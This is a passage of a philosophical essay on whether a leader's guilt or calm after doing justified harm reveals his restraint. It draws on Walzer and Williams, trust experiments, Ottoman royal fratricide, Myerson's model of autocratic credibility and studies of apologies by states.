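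Agent-regret may not predict conduct. A driver who felt nothing about the child might be just as careful on the road as before, because he wants to keep his licence. His lack of feeling seems to reveal more about how he regards the people he might hurt than about how often he will hurt them. That may be enough to concern someone deciding whether to live under his power, but Williams's claim about reluctance would give a stronger reason.

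### Whether guilt over a justified act is a mistake

Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that does the most good overall. On their view, a leader who prevents a greater disaster by ordering torture has done nothing wrong, and may deserve credit for a hard decision. If he feels guilty, he is mistaken about what he did.

Some utilitarians would want a leader to feel guilty even about justified harm. Walzer discusses R. M. Hare, who thought that a good man would feel guilty about breaking a useful rule, because people who feel this way are slower to break such rules. Walzer replies that once the leader accepts that his guilt is merely useful, he has no reason to believe he is guilty and will probably stop feeling it. It is also odd to want him to suffer if he is innocent.

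Walzer thinks people don't treat a rule as cancelled when they have a good reason to break it. Hamlet says he must be cruel to be kind, which justifies what he does to his mother but also admits that it is cruel. Williams can add that the victims still have a complaint. Neither point would convince a determined utilitarian, who can answer that people's habits of speech and feeling are mistaken.

However, guilt can be evidence of a person's character even when it is mistaken. Mr. Dewey's client could rely on the angel without asking whether her moral views were sound. If restrained people tend to feel guilty even when they have acted rightly, their guilt is evidence of restraint.

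The utilitarian reply is harder to answer when an observer sees no guilt. Some leaders may have used a theory to reason themselves out of the feeling, as Hare's good man might after talking to a philosopher, and still refuse to hurt anyone without a careful calculation. Williams would expect such leaders to eventually calculate badly, because they have lost the habit that made them look for other options. But this answer again relies on his premise, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

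### Anguish that is self-indulgent or staged

A leader's suffering may be mainly about himself. Walzer makes this criticism of the politician he finds in the sociologist Max Weber's work, who knowingly gives up his soul to do his duty. Walzer calls him a suffering servant, who lies and sends others to their deaths with a heavy heart, and tells everyone they cannot know how much he suffers. People suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, and Walzer thinks they are sometimes right. Williams also sees no value in politicians who are as ruthless as the rest but unhappy about it.

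Guilt is also easy to claim. In his poem "Spain", written during the Spanish Civil War, W. H. Auden praised "the conscious acceptance of guilt in the necessary murder". George Orwell objected in 1940 that only someone who knew murder just as a word could have written this.

Walzer's answer is that others should set the leader's penalty, because a leader who decides for himself how much to suffer can commit any crime whose guilt he can bear. He prefers the view he finds in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and then accept execution. He considers the play extreme, but likes the idea that someone who crosses a moral line should accept a fixed penalty, as people do when they break a law in protest and go to prison. A penalty set by others is harder to fake than anguish. It also ends, which suits people who don't want a leader to torment himself forever.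 But Walzer admits that hardly anyone is in a position to impose it.

Williams's account suggests looking instead at what the leader did before he decided. If reluctance has any value, it should lead him to ask for alternatives, listen to objections and turn some proposals down. Colleagues can observe this, though the public usually can't. A leader who has never refused a proposal to hurt people gives his colleagues little reason to believe he is reluctant, even if he looks miserable in public.

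### Hesitation that costs lives

A leader who hesitates when bombs are due to explode within a day may kill the people he is supposed to protect. Williams can reply that a politician can be reluctant without being in doubt. In the cases Williams has in mind, the politician often knows what he has to do, and he can do it promptly and still be disturbed by it. The supporters in Walzer's example likewise want their candidate to overcome his scruples and make the deal.

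This answer works only up to a point. A leader's reluctance protects people only if it makes him refuse some proposals that a calm leader would approve, and he will sometimes refuse one that was necessary.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often harm is necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials bring a leader 200 proposals that would each kill one person. A necessary proposal would save five people, so refusing it means four more deaths. An unnecessary one would save nobody. A calm leader approves all the necessary proposals and 20 per cent of the unnecessary ones. A reluctant leader approves only 5 per cent of the unnecessary proposals but refuses 20 per cent of the necessary ones.

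| Proposals that are really necessary | Lives lost through the calm leader's mistakes | Lives lost through the reluctant leader's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 36 | 25 |
| 60 of 200 | 28 | 55 |

With these rates, the reluctant leader does better only if fewer than about 16 per cent of the proposals are necessary. People who want reluctant leaders therefore have to believe that necessity is rarely real when officials claim it. Williams gives a reason to believe this. Political aims can seem so important that even a small chance of achieving them appears to justify the harm, and victims may lose their rights as a result. The case for reluctance is weaker for a commander in battle, who may face real necessity every hour.

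### What people think of those who accept harm

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge character as Walzer and Williams recommend. In 2013 Eric Uhlmann, Luke Zhu and David Tannenbaum reported that people can approve of an act and still think less of the person who does it. Participants read about passengers who threw a dying man overboard to stop a lifeboat from sinking. The participants thought this was the right thing to do but had doubts about the motives and character of anyone who did it. They reacted similarly to a hospital administrator who bought equipment instead of paying for an expensive operation to save a child.

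In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) asked whether such judgements affect how people behave. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, read about a runaway trolley that would kill five workers unless Adam pushed a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then learned what another person had said Adam should do, and why. The person said either that killing was simply wrong or that it was better to save five lives than one. Participants then played a trust game in which they chose how much of their money to send this person.

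The researchers repeated the experiment with other dilemmas. In one, Adam flips a switch that drops the stranger through a trapdoor. In another, he diverts the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one worker. In the last, a wounded soldier caught in a trap begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander can spare him this only by killing him.

| Dilemma | Participants | Money sent to someone who rejected the killing | Money sent to someone who accepted it |
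|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Diverting the trolley | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Killing the wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The difference for diverting the trolley was small enough to be due to chance. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication of the research, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. It confirmed that people place more trust in those who reject such sacrifices.

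Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves showed no consistent preference for people who agreed with them, so the result doesn't only reflect a preference for similar views. Participants also didn't distrust everyone who would kill, since they sent more to someone who accepted killing the wounded soldier, who seemed to want to die. Everett and colleagues think people care whether someone respects others or uses them as tools. This is close to Williams's question of whether the victim has a complaint, although the man on the side track presumably has one too.

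None of these comparisons tests the attitude Walzer admires, because his leader accepts the harm and then feels guilty about it. Another experiment comes closer, in which 292 participants learned that the other person had found the judgement either very easy or very difficult. Participants rated people who accepted the killing as more moral if those people had found the judgement difficult, by about 0.55 of a standard deviation. They also rated them as slightly more trustworthy, but chance could explain that difference. The difficulty had no reliable effect on how much money participants sent them or expected to get back.

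When participants ranked four possible partners, they were less opposed to someone who accepted the killing if that person had found it difficult. In *Cornell Oxford study provides insights on morality trust* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2016), Pizarro said that reporting great difficulty makes people less mistrustful. These results don't support a claim that strong, because people seem to think better of someone who accepts killing reluctantly without being much more willing to lend them money.

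They may be right to be cautious, since anyone can say that a hypothetical decision was difficult. A leader who had accepted a real penalty for a real decision might have impressed them more. Each group also had only about 70 people, so a modest effect on the money could have gone undetected.

*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, in which 23,929 people in 22 countries considered dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less if they endorsed sacrificing some people to save many others, and more if they endorsed doing the most good for everyone equally. Both positions are utilitarian, so participants were objecting to the use of harm to achieve good consequences, not to concern for consequences in general. But the experiment varied the leaders' principles and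 not their feelings, so it doesn't show whether regret would have restored any of the lost trust.

### Whether those judgements are accurate

All these experiments measure what observers believe. In the Edge conversation *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained why the belief seems reasonable. Someone who breaks rules whenever the consequences are good enough might one day decide to break them when dealing with you.

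In 2018, Valerio Capraro and colleagues sorted people by their answers to the trapdoor dilemma and compared how observers expected them to behave in economic games with how they did behave. Observers expected people who rejected the killing to be more trustworthy and more generous to strangers, but those people were neither. If this result is right, the participants who sent more money to people who rejected the killing were relying on a poor sign of trustworthiness.

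However, Everett and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and others in which people who were more willing to sacrifice one person for many also tended to be less averse to harming others in everyday situations with no obvious greater good. This is the closest thing to evidence for Williams's premise, because it links willingness to do harm for a good reason with less aversion to doing harm without one.

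The two findings are compatible because they concern different dispositions. Returning a stranger's money reflects honesty or generosity, while an aversion to hurting people is closer to restraint beyond what the rules require. A lender could therefore ignore what a man thinks about the trapdoor, while a villager in occupied territory would have some reason to ask him about it.

But both studies sorted people by whether they accepted the sacrifice, which doesn't separate Walzer's leader from a ruthless one. Both leaders accept it and differ only in how they feel about it. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett did separate people who found the choice hard from those who found it easy, but measured only what others thought of those people.

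## What changes when the agent holds power

In the trolley experiments, participants who distrusted someone could keep their money, but a ruler's subjects rarely have that choice. They pay his taxes and live among his soldiers whether they trust him or not. This lack of choice affects what he gains by showing guilt and what they can learn when he shows none.

### When the injured party cannot leave

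In Rosenstock and O'Connor's apology game, a guilt-prone player who expected 19 more rounds gained 19 points by apologising. That gain depended entirely on the partner's freedom to stop cooperating. A peasant who has to hand over his grain every year, however his landlord treats him, has no such freedom. The landlord collects the same grain with or without an apology, so he gains nothing by apologising.

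Most subjects have a little more freedom than this peasant, since they may be able to flee, hide part of the harvest or join a revolt. If *q* is the probability that an injured subject could withdraw his cooperation, an apology is worth 19*q* points to the ruler. If apologising means giving up 5 points, he gains only when *q* is above 5/19, or about 26 per cent. When *q* is 10 per cent, he does better by staying silent, however guilty he feels.

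A powerful person's silence is therefore weak evidence that he feels no remorse. His apology may be better evidence of remorse than a defendant's, because someone who apologizes to people who cannot punish him has no obvious reason to pretend.

A powerful agent may have another audience, though. In July 1174 King Henry II of England walked barefoot to Canterbury Cathedral, where bishops and monks whipped him for the murder of Archbishop Thomas Becket, whom four of his knights had killed in 1170 after the king raged against him. The scene resembles Mr. Dewey's whipping in the town square. But Henry was facing a revolt by his own sons and their allies, and he needed the support of the Church and of the many people who revered Becket. His remorse may have been sincere, but the apology game would predict the same timing for a king whose feelings had not changed since the murder.

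The game explains when rulers show guilt, but it may not explain when they feel it. Several of Alexander's commenters predicted that people with enough power would also feel less guilt.

### Whether powerful people feel less

The experiment closest to this question measured reactions to suffering that the participants had not caused. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) asked 118 undergraduates to rate how powerful they generally felt, using statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". They then paired the students with strangers of the same sex, and each student spent about five minutes describing an event that had caused them great emotional pain.

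Listeners who felt less powerful became more distressed and more compassionate as the speaker's distress increased. Listeners who felt powerful did not, and their heart rhythms suggested that they were calming themselves. Both groups judged the speaker's distress about equally well, so the powerful listeners hadn't simply overlooked it. Neither group judged it very well, though, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.24 between the speaker's own rating and the listener's guess.

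Powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the speaker better, and once Van Kleef and colleagues controlled for this difference, the less powerful listeners no longer responded to the speaker's distress. This fits the idea that people care less about partners they don't expect to need. It also fits Sznycer's theory, if people who feel powerful value strangers less.

Feeling powerful differs from having power, and neither student had any power over the other. The listeners also hadn't hurt the speakers, so they had no reason to feel guilty. A direct test would randomly give some people power, let them harm someone by accident, and vary whether the victim could retaliate.

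People who gain power because others choose them may start out more prone to guilt than average. Schaumberg and Flynn (2012), in *Uneasy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, found in three studies that people associate guilt-proneness with leadership. Krakovsky (2012), writing for Stanford's business school, describes one study in which groups of four or five strangers, with no appointed leader, spent about an hour on tasks such as planning a marketing campaign. The members who had scored highest in guilt-proneness were the most likely to strike the others as leaders, and guilt-proneness predicted this better than extraversion did. In another study, former managers, clients and colleagues of business students rated the more guilt-prone students as better leaders.

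These results are compatible with van Kleef's. Groups may choose guilt-prone leaders whose feelings then weaken with power, but none of these studies followed people as they gained it. *Leader emergence* reports three studies in which narcissists also tended to become the leaders of similar four-person groups. A sultan, moreover, did not need the approval of a group of equals to gain power.

Guilt-prone leaders can also make harsh decisions. In another study Krakovsky describes, guilt-prone managers were more likely than others to support layoffs that would keep a company profitable. Temporarily making people feel guilty had the same effect. Rebecca Schaumberg's explanation is that people who feel guilty towards an organisation try to live up to its expectations. The laid-off employees resemble the uninvolved person in de Hooge's experiments, who lost money so that someone else could make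 amends. By the same reasoning, a prince who believed he owed his empire a peaceful succession might be more willing to kill his brothers if he was prone to guilt.

### The law of fratricide

Sultan Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, wrote the custom of killing royal brothers into law. According to History Today's *Heads Will Roll*, he had his own infant half-brother strangled in the bath after their father died in 1451. He later decreed that whichever of his sons came to the throne could kill his brothers for the sake of *nizam-i alem*, the order of the world, and added that most jurists approved.

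Writers disagree about how far the law went. *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire*, an essay by the Turkish legal historian Ekrem Buğra Ekinci, translates the law as calling the killing "acceptable". History Today uses a translation in which it "behooves" the new sultan to kill. Smithsonian magazine's *The Ottoman Empire's Life-or-Death Race* describes the killing as a duty. This matters because permission and expectation may affect guilt differently, as the comparison of Norwegian peacekeepers and combat troops suggested. In practice, sultans had some choice. Selim I at first offered his brother Korkut a governorship, and killed him in 1513 only after Korkut had welcomed a letter inviting him to take the throne.

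The stated purpose was to prevent civil war, and the Ottomans had good reason to fear one. After the Central Asian conqueror Timur defeated them at Ankara in 1402, four of the sultan's sons fought over the throne until 1413. The Ottomans had no fixed rule for which son should succeed, so every prince had a claim.

Ekinci counts 60 princes executed over the whole history of the Ottoman Empire. Sixteen had rebelled and seven had tried to. The other 37, about 60 per cent, were executed for the public good, though they were innocent even by their killers' standards. Smithsonian magazine puts the total at 80 or more members of the dynasty over 150 years, which may include uncles and cousins.

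#### What the jurists accepted

Defenders of the practice needed little special argument to justify killing a rebel prince. For the other 37, they relied on *maslaha*, the principle in Islamic law that the public interest comes before a private one. They cited a verse of the Quran according to which civil strife is worse than killing, and the story of Moses's companion, who kills a boy because the boy would have grown up to torment his parents. They also drew on the law of war, which allows an army that would otherwise lose to shoot at an enemy using Muslim prisoners as a shield.

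The Syrian jurist Karmi, who died in 1624, counted fratricide among the Ottoman dynasty's virtues. He admitted that a sensible person recoils from it, but thought it better to kill three people to protect thirty. He also blamed the collapse of the Moroccan sultanate on its failure to adopt the practice.

These comparisons leave out how uncertain the danger was. In the story, God has told Moses's companion what the boy will become, and an army facing a human shield is already under attack. A sultan could only guess what his baby brother might do in twenty years. Ekinci, who is sympathetic to the dynasty, replies that the killings were a precaution and not a punishment. He compares them with detaining a suspect, but the authorities can release a suspect if they turn out to be wrong.

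When Osman II wanted to kill a brother before leaving for war against Poland, the chief mufti, the empire's highest religious authority, refused to issue a ruling allowing it, so the sultan got one from another senior judge. Mehmed II may have been right that most jurists approved, but a sultan could choose whom to ask and dismiss those who refused, so he would probably have found approval either way.

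### The nineteen princes

Mehmed III came to the throne in 1595, aged 29, and had his 19 brothers strangled, some of them still infants. Demirci (2019), in *Osmanlı Tarih Kitaplarında III. Mehmed’in Cülusunda Öldürülen On Dokuz Şehzade Meselesi*, finds that most Ottoman histories give the killings only a few sentences.

The historian Selaniki, who lived through the events, gives the fullest account. He describes cypress coffins that the palace had prepared before the killing. He writes that the smoke of the innocents' cries rose to the sky and that everyone's heart burned. Another contemporary, Mustafa Ali, describes an uproar in the palace that night as men took small boys from their mothers' arms.

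Friedrich Seidel, an apothecary who had come with the Austrian embassy and was imprisoned in Istanbul, described a different mood. He writes that the day after the funeral, the city celebrated the new sultan with a procession, cannon fire and fireworks. Demirci takes this to mean that people put their grief aside because they regarded the sultan as sacred. That is possible, but the palace could have ordered the celebration, and people who stayed at home might have had to explain their absence.

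The poet Nev'î, who had taught the princes, wrote an elegy for them. In it he weeps, accepts their deaths as God's decree, and says that Sultan Mehmed is rose enough for the garden of the empire, even without its buds. Demirci reads the poem as a lament and not a protest, but a courtier who meant it as a protest would hardly have dared to write more.

These reactions complicate the claim that approved violence breaks no rule. Selaniki calls the executioners mute and godless and says they ignored the children's screams. He would have had no reason to insult them if he had thought nobody did wrong. Demirci suggests he blamed them to soften his criticism of the palace. In Bandura's theory, people who kill shift responsibility to those who gave the order, whereas Selaniki shifted it from the palace to the executioners.

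The victim's standing also affected how the public reacted. When Süleyman the Magnificent executed his son Mustafa in 1553, the outcry was much greater than for an unknown infant, and poets wrote many elegies. Demirci attributes this to Mustafa's position, because people admired him and expected him to be the next sultan. This fits Sznycer's view that people react to harm according to how much they value the person harmed, though the example concerns the public's grief and not the killer's guilt.

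#### What the sultan felt

Selaniki and Mustafa Ali describe the grief of the city and the palace. Mehmed's own feelings are harder to establish. An EBSCO reference article says he ordered the killings at his mother's suggestion, then gave his brothers a lavish funeral and had them buried with their father. It suggests he may have been upset and embarrassed.

The funeral is poor evidence of guilt. Executioners strangled princes because custom forbade shedding royal blood, so the dynasty honoured its members' rank even while it killed them. A grand funeral also honoured that rank, and it reminded the public that the surviving brother came from the same great family. If the funeral did reflect embarrassment, that would have been closer to shame than to guilt.

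Vladimir_M's remark that sultans had no reputation for being tormented by fratricide is almost useless as evidence of how they felt. A chronicler could not observe the sultan in private, and even if he heard that the sultan had wept, he would have been reckless to report that his master regretted a lawful act. The histories would look much the same if half the sultans had suffered terribly.

One story shows how a prince could explain himself. The traveller Evliya Çelebi tells it, though Demirci thinks he made it up. During a ball game between the sons of Ahmed I, Prince Murad gives two of his brothers bloody noses. When his father asks why, he says that he didn't want to hurt them, but the game of this world required it, and they had recently tried to take his place. Murad later became Sultan Murad IV and had an innocent brother killed because rebellious soldiers wanted to make that brother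 sultan. Evliya wrote after Murad's reign, so he was giving the young prince an excuse for a killing that had already happened.

### Why Ahmed I spared his brother

When Mehmed III died in 1603, his 13-year-old son Ahmed I let his own 12-year-old brother, Mustafa, live. Ekinci thinks this shows Ahmed's tolerant character, but that public anger over the 19 princes may also have influenced him. History Today adds that Ahmed had not yet shown that he could father sons. If he had killed Mustafa and then died, the dynasty would have had no legal heir. Börekçi, in *A Dynasty at the Threshold of Extinction*, uses the Venetian ambassador's reports to show that this was a serious danger early in Ahmed's reign.

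Sparing Mustafa in 1603 is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because a ruthless boy with sensible advisers would have done the same. The later years are more informative, because Mustafa was still alive when Ahmed died in 1617. Ahmed's eldest son was 13 by then, so the shortage of heirs had begun to ease within about a year of Ahmed's accession. Infants often died, so one son was not much security, but each boy who survived weakened the case for keeping a spare heir. Palace factions may have protected Mustafa, but by the end Ahmed's restraint needs some explanation besides the lack of an heir.

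Ekinci and History Today both describe Ahmed as having ended fratricide, but Ekinci's own examples of Osman II and Murad IV show that the idea persisted after him. Killing every brother stopped being routine. Instead, princes lived confined to a part of the palace called the cage until they died or the throne fell vacant.

### Threats and promises

In wedrifid's view, a sultan's subjects had to trust him to kill anyone who became dangerous. "Trust" here means believing a threat, whereas the client who hires Mr. Dewey believes a promise. People believe a ruler's threat if they expect him to hurt them when they disobey, even if punishing them is a nuisance to him. To believe his promise, they must expect him to leave them alone when they obey, even if he could profit by hurting them.

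Guilt can make a ruler's promises more believable and his threats less so. Suppose he would gain 2 points by crushing a revolt and 2 by robbing loyal subjects. If he feels 3 points of guilt about any violence, his subjects can rely on his promises but need not fear his threats. If he feels none, they should believe his threats and doubt his promises. His calm after a killing suggests that guilt won't restrain him, which reassures people who want him to suppress rebels and worries anyone who has something he might want. He can make both his threats and his promises believable only if he feels guilty about hurting people who obeyed him but not about hurting rebels.

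Machiavelli's advice on fear in *The Prince* mostly concerns threats. He thought that a ruler who could not be both loved and feared was safer being feared, because people abandon a benefactor when it suits them but go on dreading punishment. He also thought that a prince need not keep his word when doing so would harm him, which gives subjects little reason to believe his promises. Yet he warned princes to avoid being hated and to leave their subjects' property and women alone. This advice implies a promise that subjects who obey will not be harmed. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the twentieth century, a threat works only if people expect to be safe when they comply. Someone told "one more step and I shoot" has no reason to stop if he thinks he will be shot anyway.

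Mehmed II's law allowed a sultan to kill his brothers even if they obeyed him, which gave them a reason to fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the throne is worth 100 points to a prince, a quiet life 40 and death nothing, and that he has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war. If losing means death, fighting is worth 30 points to him. He fights if submitting also means death, and submits if he is sure that his brother will spare him. If he is unsure, he submits only when he thinks the chance of mercy is above 75 per cent, since 0.75 × 40 is 30.

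A merciful sultan could hardly have convinced him of this, because nobody could hold the sultan to his word. Korkut's governorship had not saved him. A brother could not easily convince a sultan that he would never rebel, either. Both might have preferred a settlement in which one ruled and the other lived, but neither could trust the other to keep it. In 1481 Mehmed II's younger son Cem proposed dividing the empire with his brother Bayezid. Bayezid refused and defeated him, and Cem died in captivity in Europe.

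This weakens wedrifid's case but doesn't refute it. Subjects who feared another civil war had reason to want a sultan who would deal with rivals. But the law also helped create the danger, because a prince who lost the succession would be killed. Princes fought over the succession in 1481 and again in 1559, when two sons of Süleyman went to war while their father was still alive. These wars stopped after the dynasty began to confine its princes. Confinement did more than mercy to end them, because it left brothers without the provinces and soldiers they needed to fight. A sultan could then spare his brothers without having to trust them, since they could not rebel.

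### Why a ruler needs supporters who can remove him

A ruler who can frighten everyone may still have trouble making credible promises, even to his own side. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models this problem. A leader has to defeat the current ruler of an island and then a series of challengers, who arrive at random. He needs captains to fight for him and can pay them only out of what he will collect after winning, but once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

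In Myerson's main example, the island yields 90 points a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each captain gives up 5 points to fight a battle. A leader with 30 captains wins half the time against a rival who also has 30. At those odds, each captain will fight only if promised at least 2.5 points a year, so the leader owes them 75 of his 90 points a year.

If he keeps his promises, his position is worth 100 points to him, counting future income as worth less than present income. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 points a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. His captains can work this out before the first battle, so they won't fight for him, and he would be better off if cheating were impossible.

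What he can promise depends on what his captains can do about cheating:

| Kind of ruler | What happens if he cheats a captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ruler | Only that captain stops supporting him | About 12 captains |
| Ruler with a weak court | All the captains stop supporting him, but he rules until the next challenge | About 16 captains |
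| Ruler with a strong court | The captains bring him down at once | About 38 captains |

A court helps because captains who meet regularly find out when the ruler has cheated one of them. Myerson notes that even an empty place at court can alert the others. But knowing isn't enough if the ruler can still enjoy several years of stolen income. When the captains can depose him immediately, cheating is worth nothing to him, compared with 100 for honesty, so they can believe him. A leader who wants power should therefore give his supporters the means to depose him.

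Guilt could in principle substitute for a strong court. A ruler with a weak court would pay his captains if cheating them caused him more than 260 points of guilt, the difference between 360 and 100. That is more than two and a half times what his position is worth to him if he is honest. The captains would also have to know, before he cheated them, that he would feel this guilt. They could more easily check whether they were able to depose him.

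In *Accessing the State*, Meng sets a stricter condition, arguing that institutions such as parties and councils restrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite enough access to the state to become possible challengers. Research on dictatorships often assumes that such institutions do restrain the leader. Under Meng's condition, a council that can only advise would resemble Myerson's weak court at best.

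The Ottoman public accepted only members of the dynasty as rulers, so soldiers who wanted to remove a sultan needed another prince. Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, an Austrian ambassador in Süleyman's time, wrote that the army's demands never ended while a sultan's brother lived, and that if the sultan refused them, the soldiers shouted "God save your brother". A living brother therefore gave the army some power to hold the sultan to his word. A sultan who killed his brothers protected himself from his own supporters as well as from civil war, though not completely, because his sons could also replace him.

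Ahmed I spared his brother Mustafa, and what followed shows what the sultans had to fear. In 1622 soldiers rose against Ahmed's son, Osman II, because they suspected that he was planning to raise a new army to use against them. They deposed him, put Mustafa back on the throne and killed Osman two days later. From a sultan's point of view, wedrifid was right, since Ahmed's mercy helped make his son's death possible. The soldiers, however, had reason to be glad of that mercy, because it left them someone to replace Osman.

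Such a check protects only the people who can use it. Myerson stresses that the agreement in his model is between a leader and his active supporters, not the population. Soldiers in the capital could demand their pay, but a distant village could not depose the sultan, who might even rob it to pay the soldiers.

### Apologies by states

Neighbouring countries usually cannot depose each other's leaders, but they can arm, form alliances or refuse to trade, so signs of a former enemy's intentions are useful to them. In *Sorry States* (2008), the political scientist Jennifer Lind asked whether a country that shows no remorse for past violence seems more threatening. Her main cases are South Korea's view of Japan and France's view of West Germany after the Second World War. A state has no feelings, so its neighbours have to judge its remorse by its leaders' speeches, its schoolbooks, its monuments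 and its payments to victims.

Lind found that denial increased distrust. When Japanese politicians defended their country's colonial rule over Korea, or officials approved textbooks that played down atrocities, many South Koreans took this as a warning about Japan's intentions. But countries could reconcile without full apologies. France and West Germany had become close partners by the early 1960s, before West Germany's most thorough efforts to face Nazi crimes. By then the West German government had acknowledged the crimes and agreed to pay reparations to Israel, but many Germans still thought mainly about their own suffering.

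These findings distinguish silence about past violence from praise for it. A government that praises an old war gives its neighbours more reason to worry than one that says little about it, because the praise shows which rules the government accepts. They can learn little from its silence, which resembles a soldier's calm. Similarly, a veteran who never mentions the men he killed is less alarming than one who says he enjoyed it.

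Apologies by Japanese leaders also provoked a reaction at home. Conservatives often responded by justifying or denying what Japan had done, which alarmed the people the apology was supposed to reassure. This problem with costly signals does not arise with Mr. Dewey. A prime minister who loses votes by apologising shows that he means it, but the lost votes also show that many citizens disagree, and one of them may be the next prime minister. Lind recommended that governments acknowledge past violence in ways that provoke less resistance, such as joint commemorations that mourn the victims of a war without singling out one country.

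France may have trusted West Germany less because of German remorse than because West Germany could hardly have attacked it. Allied troops were stationed in West Germany, its own army served within NATO, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. But American troops were also stationed in Japan, and South Koreans remained suspicious. A country under outside constraints may not need to apologize to be trusted, but denying its past violence may still cause distrust.

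### Better evidence than remorse

If a ruler's calm reveals little and his apologies may be for show, his subjects need other evidence. Some of the best evidence is what he did when he could have profited by breaking a rule and expected nobody to find out. Suppose, with invented rates, that 90 per cent of reliable officials and 40 per cent of unreliable ones pass up a hidden chance to steal. An observer who thinks an official is 70 per cent likely to be reliable should raise that to 84 per cent after learning that he passed up one such chance, and to 96 per cent after three, if the occasions are independent. With similarly invented rates, calm after an approved killing changed the same estimate by only one percentage point.

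Observers learn about hidden conduct late, from auditors, opened archives or subordinates who change sides, and they hear more about thefts than about chances to steal that an official passed up. An inspector can get around this by checking accounts without warning, so that the official acts as if unobserved but still leaves a record.

Honesty with money is evidence that someone follows rules. To judge restraint beyond the rules, observers have to look at what someone did when the rules allowed harm, or when they changed. An officer whose men stop abusing prisoners only when a new order forbids it may just be obedient, while one whose men never abused them under the old orders has shown restraint. When the chief mufti refused to approve the killing of Osman II's brother, Osman found another judge rather than drop the plan, which suggests that he valued legal approval as cover and that it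 did little to restrain him.

A ruler gains little by being kind to people who cannot retaliate, such as a prisoner, a servant or a captive brother. That is why he rarely apologizes, but it also makes his treatment of them useful evidence, because self-interest is a less likely explanation for any kindness he shows. Ahmed's years of letting Mustafa live are better evidence of his character than any tears at a funeral. Such kindness can still be a performance, as when a ruler pardons prisoners in public to win over the crowd, so his treatment of prisoners whom nobody visits is more revealing.

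All this evidence concerns character, and people change, especially after they gain power. Outside constraints depend less on character. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that England's kings became better borrowers when they lost the freedom to cheat their lenders. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payments to his bankers. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could check government spending. It had also just helped to replace one king, so his successors knew it might replace another. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast took as a sign that lenders now believed the government's promises.

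A war with France also explains why the government borrowed so much, though not why people were willing to lend. The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that interest rates stayed high for decades after the revolution. Lenders may therefore have been slower to trust the new arrangement than North and Weingast thought, even though they were lending to an institution that could outlast any one king and his conscience.

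Parliament protected lenders partly because many of its members were lenders or had friends who were. It gave no comparable protection to the Africans whom English merchants were enslaving in the same years, who had no vote or representatives. Like Myerson's captains, the people who could constrain the ruler used that power mainly for themselves. A villager under occupation who wants to know whether she can rely on a commander's promise therefore has to find out who could remove him for breaking it, and whether they would do so on her behalf.
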